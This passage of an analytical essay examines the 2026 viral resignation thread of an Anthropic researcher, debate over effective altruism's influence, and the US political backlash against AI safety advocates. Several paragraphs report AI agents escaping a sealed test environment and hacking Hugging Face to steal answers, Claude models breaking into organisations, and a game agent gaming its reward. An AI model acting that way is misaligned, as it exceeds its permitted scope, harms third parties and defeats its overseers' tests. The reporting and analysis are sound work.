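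Amodei replied within the week. According to paddo, he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He shared Coxon's worry about AI systems that improve themselves, including at Anthropic, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had wanted to take the decision away from private companies, whereas Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

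### Was Coxon an effective altruist?

Coxon's opponents soon said that he had belonged to the movement before he worked on large models. Ben Goertzel, who has worked towards artificial general intelligence for decades and dislikes effective altruism, makes this claim most fully in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. He also reports that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, effective altruism's largest funders.

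The scholarship would be a real tie, since the programme was for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, but the evidence for it is thin. Goertzel cites the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip" because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. The Newspeak House link is weaker still, because a fellow need not share every donor's views. Goertzel also notes that Coxon told TIME he was inspired by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar work, but that describes his plans after resigning.

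Coxon therefore probably had some contact with institutions that effective altruists fund. It is unknown whether he considered himself an effective altruist, and Goertzel offers nothing that connects Coxon to the rationalists in particular. Hubinger, by contrast, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and has written for LessWrong and its sister forum for years. He held such views before he joined Anthropic, so his reply is less independent as confirmation, but it is still good evidence that people in senior safety jobs there hold them.

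### Why this thread spread

The first post had more than 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios, and more than 150 million the next day, according to Forlini. The count was 169 million on 13 September and 173 million by 25 September, so well over four-fifths of those views came in the first two days. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the early views as "more than 100 million people", but one person can account for several views.

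More senior people had said similar things to far smaller audiences. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, explained his resignation in a thread that got 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views.

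According to paddo, the replies made the difference, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the company and this time current staff agreed. But Altman had publicly agreed with Leike in 2024 that OpenAI had a lot more to do. It is also unclear how much Hubinger's reply added. It came early enough to help, but the thread was already spreading overnight, and nobody has published hourly counts that would show the reply's effect.

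Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives more weight to the summer's events. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had since dried out. The main reason was a series of break-ins by AI models, described in Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to steal the answers. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. Lambert also credits OpenAI's mathematical results with making people outside the industry take AI more seriously.

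Lichtenberg points to the fight over data centres. Polls turned against building new data centres in February and March 2026, at about the time Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was a bad idea to build them rapidly. Worry about electricity bills is very different from worry about extinction, but it may still have left many people ready to believe the worst of AI companies.

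Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. paddo writes that it appeared 18 minutes before the thread and that three accounts devoted to AI policy quote-posted him within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plans in group chats and asked them to amplify the thread. He calls this opportunistic media coordination, which he considers normal, and doubts that anyone involved expected the thread to spread so far.

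Others thought the attention was planned. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. If that is true, he misled people. Wang's Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Such planning can explain a burst of attention in the first hour, but it does not easily explain a post with 28 times the views of Leike's, because campaigners plan announcements all the time and most get little attention.

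Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who acted before them. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a claim is true, and each hunch has a two-in-three chance of being right. If the first two people have favourable hunches and endorse the claim, a third person with an unfavourable hunch still counts two hunches for it and one against, and endorses it too. Everyone after that also endorses it, whatever their own hunch, so the later endorsements add no information. If the claim is false, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two hunches are both wrong and the crowd endorses it. Cascades can also spread true warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

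Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its 1 million views, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's had 164,000 for 169 million, or one for every 1,030. Ordinary resharing therefore accounts for a smaller share of Coxon's reach than of Sharma's, and X's recommendations, or a few very large accounts, probably account for more.

The summer's hacking incidents are the best supported of these explanations. Sharma left the same company with much the same message seven months before Coxon, and the incidents came to light between the two departures. But the backlash against data centres also grew over those months, and one viral thread is too little evidence to tell whether the incidents, the backlash or chance was responsible.

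### Lambert's objection

Lambert accepts that Coxon acted in good faith but thinks the episode was very bad for AI. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He fears that the public has now heard the most extreme version of the argument, and that accelerationists will use it to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". That leaves what he calls a very narrow path for people who worry about AI but don't expect it to kill everyone.

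Lambert also disputes the forecast behind the alarm. Coxon and Hubinger's colleagues expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until progress is too fast for humans to oversee. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement". He argues that the gains will be real but will not compound without limit, because models are superhuman at mathematics and software but much weaker at other kinds of reasoning, and people still have to allocate computers and make decisions.

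A reader replied under the post that the Hugging Face attack was already a serious loss of control and had not required self-improvement. Lambert had found it reassuring that the agents were more or less pursuing the task they were given. The reader quoted an outside investigation's finding that the agents knew the hack was out of scope and rarely held back because of it. The reader added that obedience is not enough, because any widely used system will eventually receive a careless or malicious instruction.

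That is a good answer to Lambert's calm about current models, but it doesn't address his worry about polarisation. Newport is a better counterexample to that worry. He rejects the idea that these agents could become superintelligent, but he responded to the thread by demanding that Congress consider acting. Amodei also took a position between a ban and full-speed development. Some well-known people therefore held a middle position in the week after the thread, though they weren't the ones who got 150 million views.

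### What the companies said and what they did

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July that endorsed slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might be close to automating AI research entirely. It said that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, including ways to verify that everyone was keeping to an agreement. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan put the number of signatures above 1,300 on the day after Coxon's thread.

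| Date in 2026 | What companies and their staff said | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy |
| June | Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down collectively | |
| July | Over 1,000 employees signed the letter on pacing | After the hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses |
| 28 August | | OpenAI began training a model well beyond Astra, its best public one |
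| 6 September | Pachocki favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules | |
| 8 September | Coxon posted his thread | |
| 9–13 September | Hubinger gave his estimate and Amodei agreed with Coxon | |

The pauses are the closest thing to a slowdown, and they came before the thread. Huamani writes that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, but Nolan writes that they took steps to pause training. Nolan also says they acted partly in response to the July letter. This fits poorly with Huamani's account that each company announced its pause along with its own incident, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack days before the letter appeared.

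Amodei's position was not new in September either. In June he had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions, and the title of his September essay echoes that of the employees' letter. After the thread, Anthropic's people spoke more bluntly and more people were listening. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which seems a fair description of that first week. OpenAI could delete the clause Piper found in 2024, but Coxon was asking for restraint that neither company would accept unless its rivals did too.

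By 29 September, AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The thread may have sped up those talks, but the employees had asked for verification in July.

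## How posts reach governments, and the 2026 backlash

Some officials post on X and answer what they read there, as AI company executives do. Others get the debate second-hand, from news coverage, podcasts or advocates who brief them. In the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A senator could have attended without ever opening X, which makes this sort of influence very hard to trace. Cases where an official quotes a post and replies to it are easier to check.

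### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk at a Berkeley conference and published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended. His example was an AI-controlled boat in a video game, which he and Dario Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. The boat kept circling through the same barrel to earn points, while on fire, and never finished the race. Clark wanted AI companies to tell the public what worried them, and the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

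Clark shared the essay on X. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", quoted Clark's post and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also accused the company of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

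Regulatory capture means a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks claims that Anthropic does this by frightening the government into strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half.

Clark's essay doesn't mention any state law. Its closest match to what Sacks suspected is a remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Sacks was really objecting to Anthropic's lobbying. The company had opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the administration wanted and had backed SB 53, California's AI safety law. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that the frustration had been building for months, so the essay was probably the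 trigger for the attack rather than the reason for it.

Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The $10 million company in the example would pay nothing. This is a good answer about SB 53, but an exemption in one state's law is weak evidence of what rules Anthropic might ask for next. Sacks was still making the same charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

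Other officials and investors joined in on X. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and attacked effective altruists by name. He argued that they and the AI safety lobby had long been allies of the left and were angry about losing influence, and he accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", while Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. The attacks came in the same week as the row over OpenAI's subpoenas. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups saw the attacks as an attempt to intimidate critics.

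None of this appears to have changed a law. California had already passed SB 53, and the Senate had rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The proposal was not a response to Coxon, who posted five days later. Politico's report on the day of the announcement, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), linked the proposal to a string of AI-powered cyberattacks.

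Sanders had wanted a pause for months. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, which *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". By August, he had also written to AI companies, quoting their past promises to stop if safety fell behind, including one Anthropic made in 2023.

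Coxon's thread could still have affected how people received the bill. Sanders and Casar published its text on 23 September, and several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Coxon's example may have made it easier for them to speak, though neither Cerón Uribe nor Scholz mentions him in the remarks Cappelletti quotes.

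The bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. A literal reading of that might cover models already on sale. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

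### Trump, the Pentagon and the memo

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Press release |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns publicly | X |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | Truth Social and a phone call to a conference |
| 14–15 September | Defense Department posts "Americanism, not effective altruism" | X |
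| 18 September | Governor Gavin Newsom speeds up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies | Executive order |
| 22 September | Trump attacks a "globalist scheme" to control AI | Speech to the United Nations |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish the bill's text | Congress |
| By 24 September | A memo against Amodei circulates in the White House | Private document |

Public attention to AI rose more in one week after the thread than in the whole of the past year, according to a Blue Rose Research poll cited in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Greater attention doesn't imply agreement, but Politico found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration began attacking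 effective altruism. One poll can't establish that, and the attacks began during heavy coverage of Coxon, which could also have increased hostility.

Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Democrats of stoking panic. On stage at the All-In Summit that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump, who told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast had suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and with competition from open-source AI.

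Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thinks Trump added his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling, and the timing is consistent with this. But Basu also notes that Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start, so the podcast may have given him new ways to describe a policy he already held.

A Pentagon account published the Defense Department's post, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Gold (2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) claims that the Pentagon's post started the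 conflict and was "seemingly unprompted". But Krishnan had made much the same attack on X eleven months earlier, and the Pentagon's post appeared within about a day of Trump's.

A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote the memo. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports the adviser's claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, which is a stretch. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the movement in 2009, and Amodei denies being a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has closer ties through her husband, who once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, but she too rejects the label.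 The adviser also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to Amodei.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, instead blamed Chinese propaganda for warnings about both data centres and extinction, Bahney (2026) reported on 28 September in *Mike Johnson Claims AI Doomsday Warnings Are a 'Chinese Psyop'*. Within two weeks, leading Republicans had attributed the same fears to Democrats, effective altruists and China.

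### Johnston's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, who tried to find out who was driving the attacks on X, is not neutral. He founded The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies, and his study appeared in the group's publication, Model Republic, on 25 September.

Johnston used AI tools to search X by keyword, collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, or criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine predated Coxon's resignation and became much more common after it. Johnston thinks the interest in METR also came from Amodei's essay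 on pacing AI development, in which Amodei invited outside evaluators into Anthropic.

Many of the accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the political groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, the *All-In* podcast, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of the industry's political advocacy. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger", and by a few people on the left who think extinction talk is industry hype.

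The trouble is that Johnston picked these accounts because they were pushing the message. It is no surprise that they pushed it hardest just after Coxon's thread, when anyone with an opinion about AI was likely to post it. The ties are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose 50 accounts attacked AI safety and 30 of them had ties to the industry or the White House. That sounds damning, but it depends on how common such ties are among everyone who posts about AI policy:

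| | Accounts with ties | Share that joined in | Accounts without ties | Share that joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties are common | 240 | 30, or 12.5% | 160 | 20, or 12.5% |
| Ties are less common | 160 | 30, or 19% | 240 | 20, or 8% |

In the first row, accounts with and without ties are equally likely to join the attack. In the second, accounts with ties are more than twice as likely to join. Johnston can't tell which row is closer to the truth because he has no sample of accounts that stayed out of the attack.

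Even the second row wouldn't prove coordination, since people who have invested in AI companies can dislike regulation without being told to. A better test would compare the attackers with similar accounts reacting to the same news, to see whether the attackers shared wording or posted within minutes of one another much more often. Contracts or messages would be stronger evidence.

In November, Model Republic reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money, over more than a year, to promote articles that included attacks on "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The report makes Johnston's suspicion more plausible, though it doesn't show that anyone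 paid for the posts he counted in September. His investigation that month, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, concerned a quarrel over chip exports.

Coxon's critics made the reverse accusation. On the day Johnston published, the conservative site RedState ran *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), which repeated the claim that Coxon had a publicist. Even if he did, that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

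### The argument over effective altruist money

Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk. Sacks calls them the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argues that organisations linked to effective altruism, whose allies include former Biden officials, are pushing for rules that would handicap the United States.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a more philosophical case on 14 September. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), he calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse", with money and ideas in both the companies that build AI and the institutions that want to govern it. Effective altruists try to weigh everyone's interests on one scale, including those of foreigners, animals and people not yet born. Sankar concludes that they have no particular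 loyalty to Americans alive today. He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to understand the future and to have the right to make everyone else comply.

The advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online makes the most concrete version of the complaint in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which attacks proposals for laws that would place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. The group objects that METR, which it calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator, would gain power over the technology while claiming to be neutral. It compares evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation.

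This criticism has some merit. Effective altruist money helped fund OpenAI in its early years, and Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. If the same donors fund the research on a danger, the lobbying about it and the inspectors, the public has good reason to ask how independent the inspectors are. A law that requires evaluations could address much of this problem by making evaluators disclose their funding, or by giving the job to a public agency, which is the option Sanders and Casar chose.

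The complaint about consent is less convincing. Effective altruists are unelected, but so is Andreessen Horowitz, and both have to persuade legislators who can refuse. Sankar has interests of his own, since Palantir sells to the government and, as Amodei noted in 2025, helps supply Claude to classified government networks.

Worry about AI also reaches far beyond effective altruism. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended the same conference on AI as Sanders in September. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, explains that she opposed the ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a new Texas law protecting children. Her opposition is evidence of broad support for regulation but not for the movement's forecasts, since her worry isn't extinction. Politico's 63% is more relevant to those forecasts because the question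 was about destroying humanity. People may have picked up that fear from work that effective altruists funded, but there are far too many of them to be a vanguard.

Dislike of the movement extends beyond the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many factions rather than two sides, which fits these cases better than the administration's account does.

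### The October accord and after

Before Coxon's thread, the administration was already doing more about advanced AI than the word "hoax" suggests. In June it restricted Fable, a new Anthropic model, then lifted the restrictions by early July. By mid-August the White House had an AI framework that it had decided not to publish. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered both the restrictions and the framework.

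Events moved faster after the thread. Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September, and by the 29th the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By 13 October six AI companies had signed an accord with Trump's White House, a month after he ridiculed their leaders for asking for restraint.

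The thread may have helped bring about the accord by making AI risk a bigger political issue. But the summer's hacking incidents, the July letter from AI company employees, the talks with China and the approaching midterm elections could have had the same effect. In November the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the issue, reported that the midterms had favoured candidates who back AI regulation. Later that month AI companies were facing lawsuits over the danger of losing control of their systems.

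As of early December 2026, no published account appears to trace any of these government decisions to the debate on X. Reporters say the cyberattacks prompted the Sanders and Casar bill, and that Trump resists regulation because of competition with China and fear for the stock market. Newsom's order is perhaps the decision most likely to have been influenced by the thread, because he signed it ten days later, while possible presidential candidates were hurrying out AI proposals, but the order only speeds up a law California already had.
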